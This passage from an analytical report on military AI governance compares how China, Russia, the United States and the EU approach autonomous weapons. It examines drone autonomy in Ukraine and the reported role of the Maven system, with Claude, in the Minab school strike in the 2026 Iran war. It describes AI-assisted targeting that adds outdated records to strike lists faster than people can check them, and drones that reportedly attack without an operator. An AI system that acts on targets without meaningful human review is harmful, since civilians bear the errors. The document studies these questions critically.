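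The paper introduces the five characteristics with the phrase "include but not limited to", which is open to interpretation. It could let negotiators add further conditions and make the ban even narrower. A more generous reading is that weapons with all five are the clearest cases, and that states could later ban others. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, describes the five as "a package" in its *CCW Report* on the 2022 talks. At those talks, Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could open the way to non-lethal autonomous weapons.

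#### A basis for agreement or an empty ban

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point to the landmine treaty, which has many members but not the United States, China or Russia. A narrow ban that the main military powers joined might achieve more than a broad one they ignored. The narrow ban would also establish in law that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, and states could extend it later. China has invited others to propose more specific criteria for autonomy and learning, so its definition may be negotiable. Reaching Critical Will found that several governments had converged on China's basic structure of prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest.

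The blinding laser protocol is a fairly encouraging precedent. States agreed to it before such weapons had spread, and China accepted it even though a Chinese state company had been marketing one, the ZM-87. But the protocol bans the use and transfer of these lasers, not their development, so a treaty that copied it exactly would still allow laboratories to develop the weapons it covered.

Critics have the stronger argument about the five conditions themselves. Commanders have no use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks at random, since it could hit their own troops. No publicly known PLA project meets all five conditions, though secrecy makes it impossible to rule out one that does. The ban would not cover the swarms the PLA is developing if operators could recall them.

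China's own earlier position was also broader. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to the CCW's 2016 review conference warned that lethal autonomous weapons would make wars cheaper and more frequent and could not effectively distinguish soldiers from civilians. Indiscriminate killing was then a reason to worry about autonomous weapons in general, but two years later China would call such a weapon unacceptable only if it killed indiscriminately. The later definition therefore leaves out autonomous weapons that pick their targets accurately, even though they would still make war cheaper.

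### Who could hold China to its word?

China's foreign ministry publishes most of the country's promises about military AI, but it has no authority over the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and through which the PLA answers to the Communist Party. Chinese courts do not review military policy, and the party also controls the legislature. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026. In the United States, the law requires reports to Congress on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic took the Pentagon to court. No Chinese supplier is known to have sued the PLA over how it uses AI.

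Xi can discipline the army. In January 2026 he removed Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Investigations of other generals continued, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). With that much power, he could enforce a strict rule on human control, perhaps more thoroughly than an American defence secretary could. He could also drop the rule in private, and no institution could make him explain why.

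China's promise to keep weapons under human control is probably more sincere than critics suppose, because the party insists on the army's obedience and a weapon that did not follow orders would threaten its authority. But a weapon under the party's full control can still kill civilians. A rule that protects them needs officers who can report failures safely. ISW describes an institutional culture in the PLA that discourages innovation, and the purges are unlikely to make officers more candid.

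China has not published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, with its two stages of approval and named officials. The 2025 white paper mentions the need for a quality control system and a way to respond to risks, but describes neither. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for tests based on how risky an AI system is. China could show that it means this by publishing its own tests for a weapon.

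### China and the four tests

China's aims serve more than its own interests. Small states would be safer if no country sought absolute military advantage, and training engineers in poorer countries would help those countries whatever China gained. But China is still trying to catch up with the United States, so it gives up little by opposing military supremacy. Its calls for restraint would be more convincing if it kept making them, and applied them to itself, after the PLA had taken the lead.

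China mostly persuades by offering benefits. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and WAICO will promote technical and industrial cooperation. This is closer to what Manners called transference than to pure argument. There is no public sign that China threatened governments to make them join WAICO, although some members depend heavily on Chinese trade or loans and may not have felt free to refuse.

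The argument about equal rights probably also attracts governments for its own sake. Many have seen richer countries write technology rules without them, and China offers them a role from the start. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that WAICO membership reflected its "growing commitment" to AI and international cooperation, in a statement that did not concern weapons, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026).

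The evidence that other states have adopted China's norms therefore varies by norm. The organisation's 38 founding members, about a fifth of the world's states, suggest real support for the idea that AI governance should serve development. However, joining it, like endorsing the American declaration, commits states to little. China's five conditions have gained less support. More than 70 states have backed a different text, drafted under a Dutch chair, as a basis for negotiating on autonomous weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

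China's record is weakest on accepting binding limits that require sacrifice. It showed that it can give up a type of weapon when it accepted the ban on blinding lasers, but there is no public example of it giving up a type of military AI, and the treaty it proposes would not require it to. Committing to let operators stop every weapon at any time would be a real sacrifice for an army that expects jamming. China has accepted this principle on paper but has not offered to make it a treaty obligation.

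## Why does Russia reject new rules while claiming to act responsibly?

Unlike China, Russia does not propose even a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats say that Russian forces already obey the law of war, that the law needs no additions, and that the "responsible" use of military AI is a Western concept with no basis in that law. Russia's AI industry is weak, and much of the military's best software comes from volunteers or abroad. Some analysts attribute Moscow's position to that weakness, although the same weakness could just as well be a reason to want limits on stronger rivals.

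### The case Russia makes at the UN

Russia argues that international humanitarian law binds the people who use a weapon, whatever software it contains. In its 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, it saw no "convincing reasons" for new restrictions or for adapting the law. In its view, the official who assigns a mission and orders the weapon's use is responsible for the result. Like American officials, Russia also argues that machines may make fewer errors than people under stress and so spare civilians.

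Russia's second argument concerns definitions. In a 2024 paper, it defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. Because of the exception for ordnance, a loitering munition such as the Lancet would seem to fall outside the definition however well it found its own targets. A reusable drone that found and attacked targets on its own might also fall outside, if having an operator set its search area counted as involvement.

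Russia also wants governments to keep the highly automated weapons they already have out of any special category. It told a meeting of the OSCE, a European security organisation, that no working models of lethal autonomous weapons existed (Russian Federation, 2025). Together, these positions leave very little to regulate.

The Russian Federation (2026) set out its fullest position in a paper for UN consultations in June. It considers any discussion of bans premature until states agree by consensus on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. Russia could postpone that discussion indefinitely by withholding its own agreement on the language.

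Russia accepts only the CCW as a forum for discussing autonomous weapons. It is also willing to discuss other military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and issues recommendations. It opposes a new working group, arguing in part that the UN is short of money. It calls the REAIM summits "destructive" because, in its view, a small group of states writes standards there and tries to impose them on everyone else.

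Russia makes its best point when it asks who decides whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. The Pentagon's redefinition of the term in January 2026 suggests that the question is fair. Russia suspects that the leading countries would write standards that left them free to act and restricted countries they disliked.

But Russia also wants to keep ethics and human rights law out of the talks, along with "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it considers too subjective. Yet the same paper lists reliability first among the ways to maintain human control. Perhaps Russia accepts reliability as a goal for its engineers and objects only to making it a standard that other governments could hold Russia to.

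### What the defence ministry means by human control

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI on 26 July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia made it public at the UN in March 2023, according to CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024). Bendett's *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023) says the concept was the ministry's only official public document on AI across the armed forces at the time, and that it established human control over "many aspects" of military AI. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes it as internal guidance on human accountability.

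The concept is the closest Russian counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but Russia's 2025 submission covers it in one sentence and does not say which officials must approve a weapon or what happens if they refuse.

The submission is more informative about what Russia counts as control. It lists eight methods, among them:

- limiting the types of target;
- limiting how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates;
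- testing it in real operating conditions;
- letting only trained people operate it;
- intervening in time, or switching it off.

The list even includes supervising how factories make the parts. Each state would choose its own methods, and control need not be direct. An army could send a well-tested drone into a set area for an hour, with nobody watching, and say it was under human control. The American directive would allow something similar, because a commander's judgement before launch can be enough.

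Russia says that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" must be able to intervene during the mission, but the control system could be another computer. The European Defence Agency's white paper leaves a similar gap. Even direct human control does not guarantee lawful conduct, because the operator may want to hit civilians, as the Lieber Institute points out about Russian drone attacks in Ukraine.

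CNAS found that Russian military writers want humans firmly in the loop for now but expect technology to replace them eventually. In *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, written before the 2022 invasion, Luzin raised a more immediate worry, that officers might follow a program's recommendations so that they could blame the machine if an operation went wrong. Such deference would come from fear of punishment, though it would look like automation bias, so a better screen design would not fix it.

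### An army that borrows its AI

Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022. The department's head, Vasily Yelistratov, said that feedback from troops in Ukraine was making weapons "more efficient and smarter", according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). A year later the ministry claimed to have more than 500 AI projects under way, 222 of which it expected to finish by the end of 2023, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy*. The article also names the Era technology park, the electronics company Ruselectronics and the United Aircraft Corporation as the main organisations responsible for military AI. The figures do not measure how many of the systems worked.

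Russian soldiers have often got more useful software from civilians than from the defence ministry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels used by developers and volunteers. It finds that the ministry's old research institutes build good missiles and jamming equipment but lack the people and methods for modern software. They still rely heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what a new system should do. Their digital command network for front-line units reached production by 2018, but it had unreliable data links and coped badly with jamming. The ministry planned to start field trials of a new system, Svod, in autumn 2025.

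Civilian engineers and volunteers concentrated on a smaller problem, connecting drone operators with artillery. One of their programs, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into targeting data and has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. The deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, says that drones now carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. In 2025 the military also began collecting drone video, strike results and the performance records of individual pilots, partly to train AI models.

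According to CSIS, the Russian military considers its image and audio processing fairly mature and its text processing experimental. The defence ministry has replaced Microsoft Windows with Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, but developers still adapt foreign AI models, including France's Mistral, China's Qwen and America's LLaMA. They can download these models and run them on closed networks, which makes sanctions on software hard to enforce.

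Hardware is more difficult for Russia. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reports that Russia's AI-enabled weapons have benefited from Chinese components with both civilian and military uses. A Small Wars Journal summary of another CSIS report also lists international partnerships among the factors that sustain Russian innovation. Dependence on China could also constrain Russia if Beijing wanted something in return.

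Sanctions have cut Russia off from some established suppliers, and many IT specialists left the country after the invasion. It is unclear how many had worked on military AI, and Bendett expects the ministry's workforce data to stay secret. Recruitment was already a problem before the invasion, when Luzin found the ministry's main institute for command systems advertising for a mathematician at 30,000 to 40,000 roubles a month, or roughly $400 to $540.

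Russian specialist Vladimir Prikhvatilov of the Academy of Military Science said in January 2024 that Russia had "virtually no chances to catch up" with China or the United States, Eurasia Daily Monitor reported. The Kremlin still plans to use AI widely in its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*.

### Interest or status?

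The material explanation for Russia's diplomacy is that Russia is behind in AI and cannot risk giving up any way of catching up, so it resists definitions that might cover its weapons. The other explanation is that Russia sees itself as a great power. On this account, Moscow wants a world with several centres of power and insists that nobody should settle an important security question without it. It objects to rules written elsewhere partly because accepting them would mean accepting a lower rank.

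The two accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations:

| | Russia is keeping its options open | Russia is defending its rank |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding limits on weapons it uses** | It refuses them in any forum | It might accept them if it negotiated as an equal |
| **Voluntary pledges written without it** | It can ignore them, since they cost little | It attacks them anyway |
| **Disputes over procedure** | It raises them when a real limit is close | It raises them even when little is at stake |
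| **What could change its mind** | Limits that hurt its rivals more | A larger part in writing the rules |

Russia has not proposed limits that would slow down the leaders in AI, and it may have practical reasons for this. It is far behind in large AI models but not in cheap drones and loitering munitions, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might restrict. It may also doubt that anyone could check whether the United States was complying. Supporters of the status account argue that a country losing a technology race should want to slow down the leaders, but these possible reasons weaken that objection.

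The status account explains Russia's behaviour on pledges and procedure better than a purely material account does. Russia called the REAIM summits destructive, which seems excessive if it cares only about its weapons, because the summit documents are not binding. In March 2022, soon after the invasion, the Russian delegation held up the CCW talks with complaints that EU restrictions discriminated against it. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023) reports that on the last day of the May 2023 session, Russia insisted on removing observer states, international organisations and civil society groups from the room. The session still ended with a weak report. A purely material account can explain some of this, because voluntary standards may eventually become customary law, but the explanation is rather strained.

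Material interests, though, better explain Russia's refusal to limit its weapons than concern for status does. In the CCW, Russia has an equal seat and can block any decision. If status were its main concern, it should be most willing to bargain there, as Moscow did for decades in nuclear arms control with Washington, but it opposes new restrictions there too. The United States also resists a treaty, without any comparable worry about its status. Status probably does explain the tone of Russia's diplomacy and its hostility to harmless documents.

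Giving Russia a more prominent role in the talks might make them more cordial, but it probably would not lead to a treaty unless Russia also saw some military benefit in one.

### Whether obstruction can be normative power

Russia could answer that it is also defending a norm, state consent. International law generally binds a country only to the treaties it accepts, and small states have good reason to value that protection. If normative power does not have to be admirable, as de Zutter argues, a country might have it by preserving an old norm against a new one. Delay also makes the use of autonomous weapons seem normal, because armies buy more of them while the talks continue.

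However, Russia asks for more than the right not to be bound without its consent. The landmine treaty does not bind Russia, because Russia did not join it. Requiring consensus in a single forum would let Russia stop other countries from making a rule among themselves. A veto works even when nobody finds the argument behind it convincing, so a blocked decision is poor evidence that Russia influences other governments' ideas. Better evidence would be governments that began to defend the consensus rule because of Russia's arguments, even when the rule blocked something they wanted.

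The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said that Russia had voted against that year's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons because the resolution would undermine the CCW group. The Assembly adopted it anyway. The United States shares Russia's view that existing law is sufficient, but for its own reasons.

BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gives Moscow a friendlier audience. Russia chaired it in 2024, and that December President Vladimir Putin announced an AI Alliance Network to connect AI associations and developers in BRICS countries and beyond. In July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro called for the UN to have the central role in governing AI. That call fits Russia's complaint about exclusive Western clubs, as does Russia's membership of China's new AI organisation. But Brazil wants a treaty on autonomous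 weapons and China says it would accept a narrow one, so agreement on the UN's role does not amount to support for Russia's position on weapons.

### The four tests applied to Russia

Russia's aims go partly beyond its own interests. Its call for equal access to AI would help poorer countries, and a rule against imposing obligations on states would also protect weak ones. But Russia gains directly from removing export controls and keeping its weapons unregulated, and it has not shown that it would defend the same principles when they went against its interests. Its case for sovereignty is also much harder to believe after it invaded Ukraine, whose borders it had promised to respect.

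Russia does try to persuade other governments. Its UN papers are detailed and give reasons that those governments can weigh, and there is no public sign that it has paid or threatened states to make them agree with it on military AI. But its results in the CCW depend mainly on the veto, and removing observers from the room suggests that it does not expect to win the argument. Russia has found governments that already agreed with it, but there is no clear case of one that changed its law or its weapons because of the Russian example.

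Russia does worst on self-restraint. It has not named any AI weapon that it has given up, and its 2022 concept gives outsiders little to check. Because Russia rests its whole case on existing law, the least it can do is obey that law, and its 2025 submission says that its forces "adhere strictly" to it. But at a 2024 meeting of the CCW, which Russia considers the right place to deal with autonomous weapons, 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was breaking its obligations under the convention in Ukraine, according to Reaching Critical Will.

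## Did promises of responsible use hold in Ukraine and Iran?

Russia promised little about military AI beyond obeying existing law, while the United States promised more. In 2023 Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon official, called the country "a global leader in responsible military use of AI and autonomy" in a statement carried by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Both countries have fought large wars with AI in their targeting systems or weapons, Russia in Ukraine and the United States, alongside Israel, in Iran. China and the EU have not fought a war like this, so their promises have not been tested in one.

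### Three accounts of what a promise does

In *Sovereignty* (1999), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the most cynical account. States endorse a principle such as non-intervention, break it when that suits them, and go on endorsing it. He called this "organized hypocrisy" and thought it lasted because no authority above states could enforce the principle. Applied to military AI, his account implies that an army would buy and use the same systems with or without a pledge, and that the pledge mainly shields it from criticism.

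Frank Schimmelfennig reached a more hopeful conclusion from the EU's eastward enlargement. Several members expected to lose money or influence if poorer countries joined. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he argued that supporters shamed these members with the EU's own promises of a united, democratic Europe, until they were too embarrassed to oppose enlargement openly. This process, known as rhetorical entrapment, requires a promise specific enough to quote, critics who know what the government is doing, and a government that cares what they think.

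Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argued that norms can emerge from the way armed forces design and use weapons, often before any public debate. A government may declare that people control its weapons while its crews get used to approving whatever the system recommends. On this account, the habit matters more than the declaration because other armies copy it and officers come to see it as normal.

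The three accounts predict different behaviour in war. If Krasner is right, forces behave much as they would have without the promise. If Schimmelfennig is right, exposing a broken promise forces a government into a change it did not want. If Bode and Huelss are right, new habits form and officials later defend them as proper.

### How China, Russia and the United States behave

In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compared how China, Russia and the United States develop and use weapons with autonomous functions, and how each state's diplomats act in the UN talks. They drew on policy documents, UN papers, reports about particular weapons and their own observation of UN meetings.

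China, Russia and the United States were all investing in autonomous weapons, and none supported strict international rules. China says it wants a treaty, but its delegation showed no clear urgency about one, and researchers found no public Chinese law against developing these weapons. Russian diplomats called them a matter for the future, yet cited experience with existing systems as proof of their benefits. The Americans described human judgment as "a flexible term" and offered two naval air defence systems already in service, Phalanx and Aegis, as models of how people and machines should work together.

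The American example is the best evidence for the idea that practice creates norms. An operator of an air defence system may have only seconds to veto a shot. Earlier research by Bode and Tom Watts found that automation had left operators with fewer tasks but made the remaining ones harder. Many could not understand how the system reached its results, did not know enough about the situation, and had no real chance to question the system's output. When a government presents such systems as good examples, the limited human control that began as a response to fast incoming missiles can become the standard elsewhere.

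Engineers also make choices that nobody debates. A weapon recognises its target by a profile, such as a certain weight, sound or radar signature. With a wider profile, the weapon misses fewer tanks but may mistake more tractors for tanks. Bode and colleagues point out that the decision about how many such mistakes are acceptable can end up in the software without anyone having stated it.

The study is stronger on what the three states build and say than on what their forces do in battle. Its central claim about weakened human control comes mostly from the earlier work on air defence, not from the comparison. The argument also risks being circular, because a theory that counts everything armies do as a norm cannot be proved wrong. A practice is better evidence of a norm when officials defend it or criticise those who depart from it. The American use of Phalanx and Aegis meets that standard,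 but many battlefield improvisations do not.

### What is known about autonomy in Ukraine

Observers described Russia's use of AI in the first months of the invasion as minimal, according to Bode and colleagues. Russian officials still claimed that "high-precision" weapons, some using AI for targeting, hit only military targets. On 14 July 2022, Russian Kalibr missiles struck Vinnytsia, a city far from the front. Moscow said it had hit a meeting of Ukrainian military officials, but the missiles hit a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians. There is no public evidence that AI chose the target, but the attack is evidence against Russia's broader argument that more precise weapons would spare civilians. Precision helps only if the attacker wants to spare them and knows what is at the target.

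Autonomy became more useful as both sides jammed each other's radio links. When a "last mile" module like the one TAF Drones sells takes over, a pilot has already chosen the target. A drone that searches an area and selects its own target is legally and morally different, but it may carry the same camera and processor. Investigators who examine the wreckage can identify the chip and perhaps recover some code, but they will rarely learn whether a person or the software chose the target.

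The same problem arose in Libya. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters without direct human control. The manufacturer's head replied that the drone cannot attack unless "an operator pushes the button". Outsiders have not been able to determine which account is correct.

Most evidence about Ukraine is of similar quality. The table draws on Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of deployed systems, Asia Times reporting about Russian drones, and statements by the manufacturers.

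| System | Better documented | Claimed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Lancet** (Russia) | Wide use in Ukraine | AI that finds targets on its own, which it "reportedly" has |
| **Geran-2** (Russia) | Deployment; some use AI on older Nvidia chips bought on the grey market | What the AI decides in flight, and how often |
| **Saker Scout** (Ukraine) | Deployment | The maker's statement to *New Scientist* in 2023 that some attacks took place without an operator |
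| **THeMIS** ground robot (Estonia) | Battlefield use; autonomous navigation | Whether it uses AI for targeting |
| **HX-2** (Germany) | Supply to Ukraine | The maker's claim that it can search for and attack targets without a radio link |

Weapons makers sometimes exaggerate a system's autonomy, but they may also play it down when a journalist asks about killer robots, as the Kargu-2's maker perhaps did. A company's denials therefore need checking as much as its marketing claims.

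GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, concludes that autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. That is plausible because image recognition fails in unfamiliar scenes, but the public evidence on how often these weapons choose their own targets does not fully support the claim. Few civilians remain along much of the Ukrainian front, so a drone could seem to work well there and still be dangerous in a town.

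European companies have used the war to improve their products. Germany helped pay for drones that the Munich company Helsing supplied to Ukraine, and Helsing learned from how they performed. Its first model, the HF-1, reportedly cost too much for what it achieved, and the company moved on to the HX-2. Helsing says that a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Someone "on the loop" supervises and can step in, which is a weaker form of control than approving each attack. Because the drones reached Ukraine as national military aid, neither the EU's AI Act nor the human-control condition of the European Defence Fund applied. European restraint therefore depended on German policy, Ukrainian commanders and Helsing keeping to its stated policy.

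Krasner's account fits Russia's conduct best, since Russia kept saying that it obeyed the law while its missiles hit homes. Bode and Huelss better explain the spread of autonomy in drones. Neither army needed to announce a principle that a drone may finish an attack alone. Jamming made this autonomy useful, engineers supplied it, and other countries are now buying similar weapons. There is little sign of rhetorical entrapment, because Russia does not regard its critics as legitimate and Ukraine's supporters have little wish to shame a country that is defending itself.

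### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employees protested. The current version, the Maven Smart System, runs on Palantir software and combines surveillance and intelligence data from many sources. Like Lavender, it is a decision-support system.

The system reportedly included Anthropic's Claude when the war began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets. The distinction is real but small, since targets usually start as points of interest.

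Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one about every 86 seconds, but officers may have spent longer on each target because many teams worked at once and planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years. That preparation had produced a large file for each target, and some of the material was several years old. Hundreds of new locations had reportedly been added to the lists in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* Software can search all those files in the time a person needs to read one, but somebody still has to notice when a file is out of date.

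### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. A UN mission counted 157, and most accounts put the number of children killed above 120.

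The physical evidence points strongly to the United States. According to Just Security's legal analysis, video located by the investigative group Bellingcat shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day. Munitions experts found that fragments matched Tomahawk parts, and no other country in the war was known to have the missile. A preliminary American military inquiry also found US forces likely responsible, although Trump had publicly blamed Iran.

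The cause is less certain, because nearly everything known about it comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They agree that the basic error was an outdated record. The building had once belonged to the base and had since become a school, but the military had not updated its record of the site (Chennamkulath, 2026, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*), so anyone who trusted the record would have taken the school for a military building.

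Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike looked like a common human error. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as factors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

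The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the reporting it summarises, which lists AI as one of several causes. The March and September accounts also conflict less than they seem to. People failed to update the record, and software then added their mistake to a target list faster than the remaining staff could check it. The later account deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the full review. Still, officials might prefer to blame software rather than the commanders who ignored the warnings.

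The companies have said little to settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The software may have processed a wrong record correctly, but it could still have made that record look more trustworthy than it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His answer suggests that a supplier may be unable to tell whether a customer has kept to its terms.

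The Pentagon had not published the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. An independent team had given its results to Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official said the findings were delayed because the failures went back years and needed further study. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. Some delay is reasonable for an inquiry of this kind, but by late November nearly eight months had passed since the team submitted its results.

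#### Whether the promise held

The United States may have kept its best-known promise at Minab. American policy asks for human judgment over the use of force, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That was an opinion, but nothing public contradicts it. If he is right, an officer approved the strike and the children still died, which shows that human approval guarantees little when the person approving has no better information than the software.

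The legal duty is more demanding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong if the CNN sources are right, because checking a recent image was feasible and somebody had asked for it. The UN mission went further and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Establishing a war crime usually requires proof of intent or at least recklessness, so the ignored warnings would matter a great deal to such a case.

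Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. A Tomahawk is very different from a drone, since it flies to a place that planners have chosen beforehand. But in both cases, a person sees the target mainly through software and has little time to doubt it.

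Exposure did have an effect. Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). This gives Schimmelfennig some support, although commanders also had a military reason to avoid wasting missiles on the wrong buildings. The response fits Bode and Huelss even better, because the command expanded its use of AI after officials had blamed over-reliance on it. That could be sensible, since a program that compares old and new images might have detected the school. But it also suggests that AI-assisted targeting had become so normal that the command responded to a disaster by improving it rather than pausing it.

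### Do political systems change only the words?

A broader thesis from 2026 is that a country's political system determines how it describes military AI but not the operational result. On this view, the EU writes rules, the United States argues with its suppliers, China announces narrow principles, and Russia rejects new law, but all four end up with much the same weapons.

The thesis is persuasive about what armed forces buy. All four powers, or in the EU's case its members, are developing drones with more autonomy and software that speeds up targeting. Their official reasons differ far more than the systems they buy. Competition could explain the similarity, since each army fears facing a faster enemy, and that fear depends little on whether a country holds free elections.

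The thesis is much harder to test on conduct in war, because there are only two wars to compare and they differ in ways unrelated to politics. Russia is fighting a long ground war in Ukraine under heavy jamming, while the United States attacked Iran from the air and sea with far better intelligence. Comparing civilian deaths would mostly measure those differences and each government's intentions.

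The thesis looks weakest on what happens after a failure. American journalists obtained details of the Minab inquiry, members of Congress demanded the rest, and a military command changed its procedures. After Vinnytsia, Russia repeated that it had hit a military meeting, and it has not announced any comparable inquiry or correction. The American changes came too late for the people killed in Minab, but if the new checks prevent a strike on another school, the political system will have changed a result. The American public still has not seen the inquiry, so the difference between the two countries is smaller than it should be.

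Institutions below the level of the political system also matter. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) compares how armies buy and adapt military AI, and argues that the American difficulty is institutional rather than technological. Ukraine and the United States are both democracies, yet Ruzic treats Ukraine's wartime system as a distinct case. Such differences in procurement are not constitutional, but they are a reason to doubt that all countries will reach the same result.

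### Looking for a rule that stopped something

The best evidence against Krasner's argument would be a government delaying, limiting or withdrawing a useful AI system because of a rule. No clear public case exists among the four powers. The nearest precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which don't depend on AI.

Google gave up real business when it withdrew from Maven in 2018, and it then pledged not to build AI for weapons. But Maven continued with other suppliers. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, as Erskine and Miller (2026) recount in *Computer says, "war"*. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses but kept its ban on weapons. Meta left its ban in place but let defence partners work under looser terms. Anthropic held to two of its limits in 2026, and the Pentagon began replacing it.

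Failed weapons are also poor evidence. Helsing moved on from the HF-1 because of its cost and performance, and the American company Anduril reportedly had similar trouble with its Altius drone in Ukraine. Delay alone proves little too, since a drone may be late simply because the technology is difficult. Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined barriers that will slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as its example, and expects physical autonomous systems to spread less easily than software for analysis.

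However, a rule that works well may leave no visible evidence. If a designer knows that senior officials will ask how an operator can stop a weapon, the designer adds a way to stop it, and nobody has to reject the weapon. Google's pledge and the Pentagon's older definition of responsible AI were also rewritten, apparently because they had become inconvenient. There would have been little reason to rewrite them if they had existed only for appearances. The rewriting may have been partly for show, but it is the best sign that the earlier wording restrained somebody.

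### The records that would settle it

For Minab, a few records would answer most of the questions:

- the date of the newest image of the site that officers used, and whether Maven showed them how old the record was;
- how Maven ranked the site, and what information came with the recommendation;
- how long the reviewers spent on it, and how often they rejected other recommendations that day;
- who received the warnings about old intelligence, and what they did about them.

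The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging whether officers really reviewed the software's recommendations. They probably did if they rejected one in five. A rate of one in a thousand would mean that either the software was extraordinarily accurate or officers had stopped checking, and comparing a sample of approved targets with what was actually at each address would show which explanation was right.

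For Ukraine, investigators would need flight logs that show whether a pilot chose the target before the radio link failed. To judge the rules, they would also need a list of weapons that Pentagon reviewers or the European Commission rejected or ordered changed, and a count of attacks that commanders called off.

Governments have some good reasons to keep these records secret. Recent images reveal what a satellite can see and how often it passes. An enemy who knew which features Maven detects could hide them or paint them on a decoy. Russian engineers could learn from flight logs how to defeat a Ukrainian drone, and companies want to protect their code from competitors. Secrecy also protects officers from prosecution and governments from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to a given document. It seems unlikely, though, that Iran would gain much from learning the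 date of an old photograph of a school.

The Pentagon could release some of the information without exposing much sensitive detail. It could publish rejection rates as yearly totals, or show the full records to congressional committees in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying military AI before the government signs a contract. Each system would come with a standard document listing its tests, representative training data, suitable uses and known failures. The group argues that once a system is in service, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed. Buyers might have learned from such a document that a targeting program does not detect outdated records, but the document could not show whether anyone in the command read that warning on the morning of 28 February.

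## Does restraint cost military advantage?

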